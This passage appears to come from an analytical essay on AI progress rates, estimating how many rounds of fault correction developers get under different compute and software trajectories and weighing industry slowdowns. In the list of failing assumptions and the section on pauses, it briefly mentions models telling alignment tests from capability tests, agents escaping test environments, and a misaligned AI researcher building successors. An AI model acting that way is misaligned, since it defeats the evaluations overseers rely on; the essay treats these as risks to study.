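Strictly hardware-driven growth looks very unlikely unless governments or developers impose it, because budgets would have to stop growing and researchers would have to stop finding better software. Neither shows any sign of happening. Hardware progress might not stay slow either. In their August update, the AI Futures Project forecasters allowed for AI speeding up chip design and production. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thinks properly accounting for this effect would make it quite unlikely that AI takes more than five years to go from automating coding to surpassing experts at nearly everything.

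Hardware-driven progress in the loose sense, in which compute keeps growing for whatever reason and software contributes little, is only slightly more plausible. By the usual estimates, software already accounts for roughly two-fifths or more of recent progress, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that its share may be growing.

Compute and software could keep improving together at about the recent pace for another year or two, and that remains a reasonable expectation for anyone who doubts METR's figures. Self-accelerating software has become a serious alternative. None of these judgements comes from a survey. A survey that asked respondents to assign a probability to each trajectory would be more useful than another set of dates for AGI.

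### Rounds on each trajectory

The next table gives rough, illustrative estimates of how much time each trajectory would leave for correction. They assume that each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute adds 6.5 points to the capabilities index, the slope that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, and that developers have until the index rises by 17 points to correct a fault. That is the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, chosen only because it is familiar.

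In the last column, which covers faults that are hard to find, each round takes ten months. Developers spend seven of those months finding the fault, as Anthropic did with its breach of January 2026.

| Trajectory | Points a year | Time for 17 points | Three-month rounds | Ten-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips only, 1.4× a year | 2.2 | 7.8 years | 31 | 9 |
| Better chips, with software slowing in proportion to compute | 3.8 | 4.5 years | 18 | 5 |
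| Compute from all causes, 4.5× a year | 9.8 | 21 months | 7 | 2 |
| Compute at 4.5× and software at 3× a year | 16.9 | 12 months | 4 | 1 |
| Compute and software, both 1.9 times as fast | 32 | 6 months | 2 | less than 1 |
| Compute at 4.5× a year, software progress ten times as fast | 81 | 2.5 months | less than 1 | less than 1 |

The second row is more realistic than the first, because researchers would keep working if budgets stopped growing. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, though, researchers would find improvements more slowly because they would have less compute for experiments. Developers would then have 18 rounds instead of 31, which is still more than four times as many as at the recent pace.

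Hardware-driven growth in the loose sense would give developers only three more rounds of trial and error than growth driven by compute and software together. If a fault takes ten months to find and fix, they would get one extra round.

The row for compute and software together is close to what has happened. In August, the AI Futures Project put the index's growth at 15 points a year, and the index rose at just under 16 points a year over the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The agreement is partly luck, because with compute growing 4.5-fold a year and a slope of 6.5, growth of 15 points a year implies that software improves only about 2.2-fold a year, near the bottom of the range that Anson Ho considers plausible.

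The slope may well be too steep, because a line fitted through all models attributes some of the gains from software to compute. If the slope were 4, software would have to improve about ninefold a year to explain the observed pace, which is close to Ho's best guess. Growth in compute from all causes would then leave time for 11 rounds of correction, and better chips alone would leave time for about 50. The time gained from slower progress is therefore uncertain because past software progress is uncertain.

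Other assumptions could fail too:

- The span may be far shorter than 17 points for some faults. If a fault first shows 3 points before it becomes dangerous, developers get about five rounds on better chips alone and none at the recent pace.
- Points may not mean the same thing at every level. A gain of 5 points might make little difference to a chatbot and a great deal to an agent that can break out of its test environment.
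- The length of a round may change. If AI sped up repair and testing as much as it sped up research, developers would get the same number of rounds in less time. Testing may get harder instead, since researchers listed in METR's *Notes* found in November that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of ability.

### Slowing down on purpose

Developers could also gain rounds of correction by agreeing to go more slowly. If they limited new models to 5 points a year, the 17-point span would last almost three and a half years, enough for 13 three-month rounds, compared with 4 at 15 points a year. They would get much of the benefit of slow hardware growth without a shortage of chips, money or electricity.

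On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. By December, Amodei had written a second essay on what AI laws should contain, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*.

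Others want more than a slower pace. Lifland and colleagues would ideally like an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that a misaligned one would build its successors. Christiano wants developers to stop some of the research that makes AI more capable until they can make it safe.

Competition is the most obvious obstacle to slowing down. A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead, and a country may fear the same. Christiano worries that rivalry between the United States and China, together with leaks of AI technology, could leave developers unable to stop even after they recognise the danger. He sees this as a reason to pause early, but someone who expects a rival to break any agreement could see the same rivalry as a reason not to pause at all.

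An agreement also needs a measure of pace that outsiders can check. OpenAI has proposed the *perplexity* of its base models, which measures how badly they predict text before post-training. Perplexity is easy to define and hard to distort by tuning a model to benchmarks. But it would miss improvements in post-training, the part of the work that forecasters in the 2025 survey thought most likely to accelerate, so a developer could keep its base models within the agreed limit and still produce much more capable agents. A limit on compute would not account for improvements in software, and any slowdown that let chips accumulate could create the hardware overhang discussed earlier.

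Calls to slow AI development have changed little so far. Anthropic kept training new models while its chief executive called for restraint, and by December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. A company can want the whole industry to slow down and still hurry, because it gains little by being the only one to wait.

A slowdown would help only to the extent that developers used the time to find and fix faults. Mowshowitz writes that he wants more time because he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well. He also warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027.
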